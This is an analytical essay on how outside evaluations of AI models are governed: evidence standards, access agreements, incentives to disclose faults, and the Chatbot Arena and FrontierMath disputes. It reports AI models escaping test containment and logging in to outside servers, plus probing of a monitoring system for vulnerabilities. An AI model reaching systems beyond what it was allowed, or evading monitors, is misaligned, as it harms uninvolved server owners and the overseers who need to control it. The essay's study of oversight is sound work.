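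By the same reasoning, a disputed score does not justify an emergency halt if the operator can correct it before anyone relies on it. Continuing the test then does little harm, so H is close to zero. A rival who thinks the pass mark is too lenient can wait for a normal decision.

A low threshold would still allow abuse if every complaint stopped the test. Ten false complaints about the same environment, each causing a three-hour halt, would take up 30 hours of a 72-hour test. The operator can prevent this by refusing a second halt unless the later complaint contains new evidence or the settings have changed since the last check. It can apply this rule to anonymous complaints too, because the rule doesn't depend on who complained.

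MLPerf discourages weak objections by requiring objectors to cite the rule that was broken, but its submitters know the rules well. A shop owner who has never seen the rules can't do this, so what she must show to bring a challenge should depend on evidence she can realistically have, such as her own logs.

Deadlines should also differ between objections to a score and reports of harm. One week works for MLPerf because every reviewer has the code from the first day. A week would be far too short for a containment failure, since Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January. An operator could close objections to a score after a fixed period and still accept reports of harm at any time.

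Challenges to a rule are the hardest to protect from obstruction, because an engineer can't settle them quickly. An operator could consider them at fixed times, perhaps twice a year, and keep the existing rule in force until then. That would be reasonable for a disputed pass mark. But six months is a long time to keep a dangerous rule, such as one that lets models contact strangers' computers. A reviewer should therefore be able to suspend such a rule before the next scheduled review if a complainant has credible evidence that it could cause serious harm.

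## What information does an outside challenger need?

The shop owner who found a model trying to log in to her server had her own logs. They may be enough to halt a test, but she can't learn from them whether the operator meant to leave its network open, who approved the settings or how many other servers the model contacted. The operator and its members hold the records she would need to find out, and they have some good reasons to keep parts of those records secret.

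### What would settle a dispute

An operator accused of running a bad test will usually make at least one of five claims in its defense.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The environment was isolated | Configuration history, network logs and a connection test from before the run | A contract that promises isolation, or a prompt telling the model that it is offline |
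| The rule was followed | The rule in force that day, the approvals and the actual settings | The current version of the rule |
| The score is correct | Scoring code, transcripts of every attempt, and the exact model and safeguards tested | A plausible ranking |
| All incidents were found | The number of runs searched, the method, and how often it catches known incidents | A count of the incidents found |
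| The fault was fixed | A record of the change and a check that detects the old fault but not the new settings | An announcement, or a later run without trouble |

To check isolation, a reviewer needs both the configuration history and the network logs. A configuration history lists every change to the settings, with the time and the person who made it. On its own, it shows only what the engineers intended. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models got out through an unknown flaw that no list of settings would have revealed. Network logs alone would miss an open connection that no model had used. The logs should come from equipment outside the test environment, since a model that is good at hacking might alter any records inside it.

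Approval records matter most when the operator took a risk on purpose. In UK AISI's July 2026 test, a configuration history would have shown nothing wrong, but a dated approval would have shown when the decision to allow the open connection was made.

A score can be wrong even if the operator graded every reported attempt correctly. Suppose a model passes a hacking test if it succeeds in no more than 10% of attempts, and the operator reports two successes in 20. The operator ran 25 attempts but discarded five as technical failures. If two of those five were successes, the model succeeded in four of 25, or 16%, and should have failed. A reviewer can discover this only from the transcripts of the discarded attempts.

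OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* has a similar list of what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. With that information, a challenger could often tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testers made too little effort to bring it out.

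The claim that all incidents were found is the hardest to support. One way to test a search is to plant fake incidents among the transcripts and count how many it finds. If it finds all *n* of them, the lowest detection rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 47% for four planted incidents, 90% for 30 and 95% for 59. These rates apply to real incidents only if the planted ones resemble them, and nobody can be sure what an undiscovered incident looks like.

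An operator that hasn't done this can at least avoid overstating what its search showed. METR (2026) wrote that it had made an initial scan of its own evaluations and currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. An outsider can't refute that statement by finding a single missed case, but it is also a much weaker claim than "there were no incidents".

Proving that a repair worked is easier, because an engineer can run the same connection test on a saved copy of the old settings and on the new ones, without running a model in either. The test should reach an outside address from the old environment but not from the new one. If it can't reach the address from either, it can't detect the fault, so the result isn't evidence that the repair worked. The reviewer also needs a list of other environments with the same component, because the operator may have fixed only the one that caused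 trouble.

### Hearing of a fault three months later

A customer may have no reason to doubt its test until the operator discovers a fault while working for someone else. SC Media therefore proposes a right of retrospective mapping. When an operator finds a serious fault in its infrastructure, a customer could require the operator to report which of the customer's past runs used the faulty configuration.

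Suppose a developer does 500 runs on a platform in early June. On September 1, the operator finds that build 41 of its environment had an open internet connection. The contract includes the notification clause that SC Media proposes, so the operator warns the developer. A useful notice identifies the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and which evidence the operator has examined and which it hasn't yet.

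The developer then asks which build each of its 500 runs used. The operator's records show that 320 used build 41 and the other 180 used a later, closed version. Network logs show outside connections in four of the 320. The developer can read those four transcripts the same day, warn anyone its model reached, and rescore the test without those four runs. If it used the score to decide on a release, it can check whether the decision still makes sense.

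The result is much less useful if the operator deleted its network logs after 60 days. The developer then knows that 320 runs had an open connection but not which ones used it, so it has to read all 320 transcripts. If the operator also failed to record which build each run used, all 500 runs are in doubt. SC Media warns of both problems, and adds that different teams may run the test and manage the environment.

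The right therefore depends on how well the operator keeps records. A sensible retention period would be at least a year, given that Anthropic didn't find an incident from January 2026 until August. Storing transcripts that long costs money and gives a thief more to steal. But the build number and a list of outside connections take up very little space, so an operator could keep those much longer.

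The mapping would probably have made little difference to how soon Irregular's customers heard of the fault, because Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July. But a customer could have used the mapping to check whether its runs were relevant, and whether the single underlying issue Irregular described explained its own incidents.

The proposal has two gaps. The operator does the mapping itself, so a customer who doubted it would need permission to have a reviewer check it against the original records. The right also belongs only to customers, so the owner of a server that one of the four runs reached would still depend on the developer to tell her about it.

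### AEF-1 and the conditions for a serious evaluation

AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote the standard, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the first version to December 2025.

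Adan and colleagues summarize its conditions:

- Access. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions of their own to the model. Ideally they can also examine its internal workings.
- Resources. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to do so thoroughly.
- Analytic freedom. They decide what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results.
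- Transparency. They explain their methods, so that readers can judge how much the results show.

SecureBio has turned some of this into rules for its own work. It discloses which versions of a model it had access to and states in its public report if that access was insufficient. Readers can then tell whether an evaluation that found no danger had enough access to detect it. SecureBio also discloses its funding and refuses any money that depends on the results.

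These conditions would give a challenger much of what they need to dispute a score. They help less with containment, because an evaluation could meet all of them in an environment with an open internet connection. AEF-1 also assumes the evaluator already has access, as Adan and colleagues point out, so the shop owner can't use it to get access.

Ordinary practice still falls well short of the standard. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

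A binding rule may be more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft of the EU's rules would let the European Commission demand model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), inspection of hosting infrastructure and system state, and every level of access that a provider's own employees have. Inspecting the infrastructure would let officials check an isolation claim directly. However, these powers may not cover the servers of a separate testing company such as Irregular.

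### How much an auditor can conclude

Two auditors can both report that a test was sound even though one read a summary and the other inspected the servers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. They designed the levels for audits of developers. Applied to an operator's claim that its environment was isolated, the levels would permit roughly these conclusions:

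- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. Here that might be "the logs we received for this test show no outside connection".
- AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organization. The auditor might conclude that the operator has a working process for isolating its tests, after interviewing engineers and comparing settings with approvals.
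- AAL-3 would have the auditor take still less for granted. The finding could cover the full range of relevant systems and procedures, and rest on logs that the auditor collected.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception, such as the operator deleting or faking logs in a way that changed the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently promise to detect determined, skillful deception. The report on Irregular's incidents wouldn't qualify even for AAL-1, because Irregular, the operator, wrote it.

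Brundage and colleagues want every finding, even one at a high level, to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. A finding that a test environment is isolated should name the version the auditor checked and expire when an engineer changes the network settings. Otherwise, the operator could keep citing the audit after the environment has changed.

### Why both sides keep secrets

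A deeper audit requires more confidential information, and the developer isn't the only party with something to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. The problem arises when both overlaps contain something:

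P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

A developer's secrets include the model's weights, architecture, training data and the details of its safeguards. Competitors could copy some of these, and attackers could use the details of the safeguards to get around them. But evaluators can run more powerful tests if they can look inside the model, and they need the training data to tell whether the model has memorized the answers.

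The evaluator wants to keep its unreleased questions out of the developer's training data, and sometimes to hide its methods too. Even a developer that knows only the metric can distort its score. For example, if it learns that the evaluator will count only how many dangerous requests a filter catches, it can make the filter block nearly everything. But the developer has a legitimate reason to monitor the evaluator, which is to check that the testers stay within the agreed limits and protect the developer's secrets.

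Usually the evaluator, rather than the developer, gives up some confidentiality. Evaluators often reach a model through an online service that the developer runs, which in principle lets the developer record every question. Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers offer not to retain data, but it is unclear whether outsiders could verify this. Because of this risk, the ARC-AGI benchmark has a "semi-private" set of questions for such models, which are not tested on its fully private set.

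Some conflicts between a challenger's need for information and a developer's need for confidentiality are easy to resolve. For example, a challenger may need to know that the model an evaluator tested is the one the public now uses, while the developer may fear that a detailed version description would reveal the model's architecture. Giving each version an arbitrary identification number solves this, as long as the developer can't secretly reuse a number for a different version.

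Evaluators who keep their methods secret from the developer can miss problems. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read the final report of an early outside audit and realized that they could have helped the auditors find more problems if they had known the methods. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving evaluators more information about the model instead of having them share their methods, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer knows. That seems right for a disputed test, where the challenger is unlikely to want the other side's help in designing the check.

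The operator of a shared platform has secrets of its own, such as simulated companies it wants to sell again. It also sees material from every member. An objection to its environment can therefore expose several companies' information at once, including that of members not involved in the dispute.

### Four ways to share evidence

| Method | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Full records, to a few people who can't take copies away | Staff time on both sides; little chance to repeat the work later |
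| Redacted record | Part of the evidence, to anyone | Little money, but perhaps the decisive evidence |
| Trusted intermediary | Both sides' secrets to the intermediary; only the result to everyone else | Loss of control, and another organization to trust and protect |
| Cryptography or secure hardware | In principle, nothing except the answer | Difficult engineering, and so far only narrow uses |

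A secure room suits records that a reviewer needs to read in full. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The main risk is that visits are too short. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

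Redacted records take little effort to produce and reach the most people, but readers can't tell whether a missing passage protects a trade secret or hides a failure. A reviewer who has seen the full text can help. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received an unredacted copy and commented on the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence that the public can't see.

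An intermediary can hold the test questions and run the model, so neither side sees the other's material. NIST (2026) does something similar as the neutral host of its tests on unreleased data. The operator of a shared platform already acts as the intermediary for scores. But in a dispute over its own network, the operator is the accused party, so someone else would have to examine the records.

Cryptography is the most attractive method in theory. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and a secure enclave is a part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't look into. Bucknall and colleagues found that the proposed proofs assume the model's owner sees the whole audit, so they don't protect the evaluator's privacy. One trial of secure enclaves protected both sides better, but it could only run benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture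 to the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would prove an online service isn't logging an evaluator's questions.

A hash, a much simpler cryptographic tool, would help with configuration disputes. Before each run, the operator could compute a hash of the settings file, which serves as a short fingerprint, and deposit it with an outsider. If anyone later edited the file, its hash would no longer match the deposited one. The hash takes almost no effort to compute and reveals almost nothing about the settings, but it can't show that the original file was accurate.

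For most containment disputes, a secure room and a published summary would probably be enough. The reviewer needs to inspect settings and traffic, which takes days rather than months, but doesn't need the model's weights or architecture. Disputes over scores are harder because the reviewer may also need the secret questions, so an intermediary is more useful there.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

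In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly explain the nature of a redaction and dispute it without revealing the redacted content, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

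METR has the highest of three tiers of access and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less information. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

SecureBio's own rule requires it to disclose in its public reports when its access was insufficient, but Anthropic could in principle block a report containing that disclosure. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review.

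OpenAI set out its principles for outside assessors on September 22. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reports that OpenAI would get time to fix the problems assessors find before publication and may request redactions. OpenAI wants assessors to examine "safety claims", which are specific statements about a model that can be tested against evidence. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. It must state its assumptions and the risks that remain.

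Assessors would check these cases, test safeguards, measure dangerous abilities and investigate serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists principles that include clearly agreed questions, transparent methods, independent and competent assessors, and access in proportion to the task, within legal, security and intellectual property limits.

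Delaying publication to allow time for a fix is reasonable if the finding would help an attacker. Publishing a route out of a test environment before anyone has closed it would invite further breaches. But Irregular said it fixed its fault the same day, so a similar case would justify very little delay. A company could also use an open-ended delay to hold back a report until after a product launch. A fixed limit that only the assessor could extend would remove most of that temptation. Delaying publication should never delay a warning to the people whose systems a model reached.

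In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, depending on the task, the material they receive includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions.

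Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length, show how much the details of such an agreement matter. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

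That last rule matters because many useful leads start as conversations. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor could hear a similar warning without the public hearing it, although the public might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Critics consider the assessors' access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Both may be right, but these terms give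 less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Is access the same as evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised access. A hard test of the title's claim is whether it holds when a competent evaluator has unusually good access.

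In its report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also said that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue.

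METR got evidence from its access, while outside readers got an estimate, part of the reasoning and a statement that important findings were missing. Readers can't check the estimate, though they can give it some weight because METR has little obvious reason to invent it. The Brookings claim is therefore right about the public but too strong when applied to METR.

Even evaluators with access can still lack evidence. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the AI agents' analyses of the Hugging Face breach were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI. More documents wouldn't have fixed that without more time to read them. Access also doesn't help if nobody kept the records, such as the network settings of a run from three months ago.

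Publishing everything could expose weaknesses that attackers, or the models themselves, could exploit. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing a full account before these were fixed would have shown an intruder how to avoid detection.

Sharing secrets with more organizations also carries a risk. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026, although METR believes that neither this incident nor another that year exposed sensitive information. In a report on such risks, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2026), a British defense think tank, matches types of access to the threats they create. Google supported that project, and developers benefit if people take the risks seriously, but METR's experience suggests that the risks are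 real.

This is a good argument for withholding technical details for a while. It doesn't justify withholding the fact that a fault existed, how many runs it affected or whether the operator has fixed it. Knowing that six of 141,006 runs reached outside systems would help an attacker very little.

### Who should see what

After a containment failure, an operator could divide the information as follows:

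- The public gets the dates, the rule that failed, the number of runs searched and affected, the number of members and outside organizations involved, and the result of the check on the repair. It also gets a description of anything the reviewer couldn't examine. With a notice like this in August 2026, readers would have known that Irregular had a fourth affected customer, even without Google's name.
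- Each member also gets the settings, transcripts and network logs of its own runs, along with any corrected scores. It doesn't need its competitors' transcripts, which could reveal what an unreleased model can do.
- A cleared reviewer, whom the operator and members have vetted for security but can't control, sees the records of all members, the scoring code, the unreleased questions, the names of harmed organizations and any weaknesses that remain open. Only someone with this view can check whether one fault explains several incidents or whether the operator left a customer off its list.

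The shop owner, who fits none of these groups, needs to know when the model entered her server, what it did there and whether it copied or left anything behind. The reviewer can tell her all this without revealing the test questions or anything about how the model works. If she wants to sue, she also needs the developer's name. A developer's preference for anonymity is a weak reason to withhold it, since she never agreed to take part in the test.

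## How do the incentives of operators, members and outside reviewers differ?

After a containment failure, a full public notice would help other developers and warn people whose systems a model may have reached, but the operator would bear much of the harm, through lost customers and perhaps lawsuits. Strict rules and bad results likewise burden some parties while benefiting others.

| Party | Strict rules | Early disclosure of a fault | A model that fails a safety test |
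|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Fewer accidents, but slower and costlier tests | Credit for honesty, but lost business | Evidence that the test can detect danger, but an unhappy customer |
| Member | Scores that others trust, but delays | Control over how the news comes out, but bad press | A warning before release, but a late or restricted product |
| Outside reviewer | A clear standard to check against, but more work | Evidence to examine, but no scoop | Attention, but perhaps a colder welcome next time |

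People outside the platform, such as the shop owner, would benefit from strict rules and early disclosure and would give up almost nothing, but they have no vote. Members have more influence because they can take their business elsewhere. However, before signing a contract, customers can compare operators' prices and turnaround times much more easily than how well the operators isolate their tests, so competition probably rewards speed more than safety until there is an accident.

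### Who pays the operator

A commercial operator needs repeat customers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favorable assessments. But the operator also has a reputation to protect, especially if its results are public. Sacra's investor research report *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* says that the company behind the LMArena leaderboard, now called Arena, has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. Those tests would be worth much less to developers if nobody trusted the public ranking.

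A consortium such as MLCommons is likely to be better at enforcing its rules than at tightening them, because its members compete with each other but all gain from rules that are easy to meet.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it must raise money and persuade developers to share their models. CNBC reported that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Funding on this scale makes it easier for a nonprofit to refuse payment from developers, but the nonprofit still needs them to grant access to unreleased models.

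A public operator doesn't need to sell anything. Thurnherr and colleagues see independence, information security and access to classified material as its strengths, and cost as its main weakness. They cite a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries, in which public bodies, or private reviewers they appointed, tended to do more of the auditing where risks were high and information was sensitive. But too much public involvement might make the regime less efficient. A public operator can also expose people outside its tests to risk, as UK AISI did when it gave models open internet access.

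### When does it pay to report a fault?

Suppose an operator discovers that one of its test environments had an open internet connection. Reporting the fault would cost it 10, in invented units, because some customers would leave. Hiding the fault would cost nothing if nobody found out, but 40 if someone did, because customers would also wonder what else it had hidden.

If the chance of discovery is q, hiding the fault carries an expected loss of 40q. A purely selfish operator therefore reports the fault only if 40q is greater than the loss of 10 from reporting it, which means q must exceed 25%.

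If victims, customers and journalists together have a 15% chance of uncovering the fault, hiding it costs the operator 6 on average. That is less than the cost of reporting it, so the operator keeps quiet. If an outside reviewer also has an independent 30% chance of finding the fault, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%, and the chance of discovery rises to 40.5%. Hiding the fault then costs 16.2 on average, which is more than the cost of reporting it.

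In this example, a reviewer needs only a 12% chance of finding the fault to change the operator's decision. If six runs were affected, a random 2% sample of run records would fall just short, with an 11% chance of including at least one affected run.

The reviewer adds little to q if the operator can block the report. A right to publish can therefore make an operator more honest even if the reviewer never uses it.

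Keeping records for longer has a similar effect. If outsiders have a 3% chance of uncovering the fault in each month that the logs exist, their chance of uncovering it is 17% over six months and 31% over a year. An operator that deletes its logs after six months therefore has less reason to report the fault than one that keeps them for a year.

In general, the threshold is the operator's loss from reporting a fault divided by its loss from being caught hiding one. Doubling the loss from being caught to 80 lowers the threshold to 12.5%, while doubling the loss from reporting to 20 raises it to 50%. Customers who abandon an operator as soon as it admits a fault may therefore teach other operators not to report theirs.

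The model leaves out conscience and legal duties, which would make reporting more likely. It also leaves out the harm that silence causes everyone else. The selfish operator's calculation stays the same even if other operators have the same fault and it later causes 200 units of harm to strangers.

### Why a member may wait

Members face the same choice, but they have an extra reason to delay. The first company to disclose a problem gets most of the attention, while later ones can say that others had it too.

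Suppose a member loses 10 if it discloses first, 4 if it discloses after another member and 40 if a journalist exposes it. The member estimates a 65% chance that another member will disclose first in the next month and a 5% chance of exposure. If neither happens, it will disclose at the end of the month and lose 10. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.65 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.30 × 10 = 7.6, which is less than the 10 it would lose by disclosing now. With the 65% unchanged, waiting would remain better until the chance of exposure reached 13%.

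But the 65% figure holds only if another member is willing to go first. If every member reasons this way, they all wait and the fault stays secret.

Disclosing a failure first also has advantages, since the company can describe it in its own words and take credit for finding it. Its disclosure makes silence riskier for the supplier's other customers, because reporters start asking who else used the supplier. Irregular's customers disclosed at different times, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove that any of them waited for tactical reasons.

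An operator could remove most of the advantage of waiting by naming all affected members on the same day. It would need members to agree to this in the contract, before anyone knows whose model will cause trouble.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Companies can also be selective about which scores they publish. The LMArena leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena, uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn visitors' votes into scores. The method gives each AI model *i* a strength π<sub>i</sub> and assumes that it beats model *j* with probability π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>).

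In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The main study period ran from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025, which let them count the anonymous models that developers were testing before release.

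*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 27 private variants to Meta, tested shortly before the company released Llama 4, and ten to Google. It found none from academic labs. Including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks brings Meta's total to 43. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of their other variants.

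Singh and colleagues also found that the site's data went mostly to a few companies. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To test how much the data helps, they trained a small model with different amounts of it. On a test made from Arena prompts, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival when trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The data seems to have made the model better at Arena-style questions but not better overall.

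Eight of the 13 co-authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that the study grew out of Cohere's complaint that its model seemed to be getting too few comparisons. When the company asked the organizers about this in November 2024, it learned that some developers were testing several variants privately. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the analysis carefully, but a researcher with no model on the site might never have heard of the private testing.

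LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It denies that there was an "unstated policy", saying that the site published rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024. The rules, which Willison (2024) quoted the following month, did say that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. But the quoted passage doesn't mention testing many variants at once, and LMArena promised in its response to make this explicit. So the public could have known about private testing, but probably not about its scale.

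LMArena also said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. This is a fair answer to the charge that LMArena turned developers away, but it doesn't show that smaller developers knew what they could ask for.

The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena gave open models' share as 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues' study of reporting 8.8%. The study's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

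### What picking the best of ten does to a score

Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good variants, whose scores differ only by luck, such as which visitors happen to vote. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest will on average be about 1.54σ above the mean. The figure is 0.56σ for two variants and about 2σ for 27. A developer that publishes only the highest score therefore overstates the variant's quality by this amount on average.

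Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If these margins are 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, and the best of ten submissions would gain about 17 points by chance.

The paper's simulations suggest a bigger effect, but its figures conflict. The effect is roughly 100 points for ten variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and LMArena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The estimate of 17 points is much closer to LMArena's figure than to either simulated one.

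LMArena is also right that a 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary noise, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because the strategy exploits such noise.

LMArena's better argument is that the effect of luck shrinks as more votes come in. Votes cast after the choice of variant are not biased toward any variant, so if luck in the first 1,000 votes added 17 points to the chosen variant's score, another 2,000 votes would reduce that bonus to about 6.

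Fresh votes don't remove real differences between versions, however. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. If visitors really prefer one version, LMArena sees nothing wrong with helping the developer find it. That seems reasonable if visitors' preferences reflect quality and the public gets the same model. The public didn't get the same model with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a customized model, optimized for human preference.

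A developer wants a low score on a test of dangerous skills, so it would publish its lowest. A model passes the cyber test if it succeeds in at most two of 20 attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 25% passes about 9% of the time. If the developer can run the test ten times and publish one result, it has a 62% chance of getting at least one pass. Readers therefore need to know how many times the developer ran the test.

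### What the leaderboard changed

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. They also asked for a full list of retired models, because they found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 models while listing only 47 as retired.

Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Arena's April 2026 policy adds conditions for models that appear on the platform before general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

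Developers can still test several private variants, withdraw them and keep their scores secret, and the policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants. Arena has made its published scores more reliable but still allows the practice that most concerned its critics. This suits Arena commercially, because it needs the public to trust its scores and developers to keep bringing it their unreleased models.

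### Who paid for FrontierMath

A company that pays for a benchmark can gain an advantage even if every published score is accurate. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems made by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on it, while models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on December 20, the day of the o3 announcement, according to Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized for Waiting to Disclose Funding From OpenAI*.

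Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI withholds so that it can test models independently. Epoch AI can test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with others. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

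Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems didn't know that OpenAI was funding the work. A contractor using the name Meemi explained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided email to keep the problems from leaking. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in a reply and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the problems.

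The contract was only part of the reason, because Epoch AI says it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work but told only some of them. The public had even less information. Ars Technica had reported in November that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the problems in training. Under such an agreement, a developer could still run the benchmark on many unfinished versions of a model and keep whichever changes raise the score. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, which would rule this out if true, but outsiders couldn't check his claim.

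Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed o3's 25% score was legitimate. But he said Epoch AI was still developing a withheld set of problems and couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on them. Besiroglu had described the set as if it already existed.

Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. This lets people decide whether to take part and how far to trust a score, but OpenAI remains a customer and has commissioned further, harder problems from it. Epoch AI had approached several funders before OpenAI, so without OpenAI's money the benchmark might have been smaller or might not have existed.

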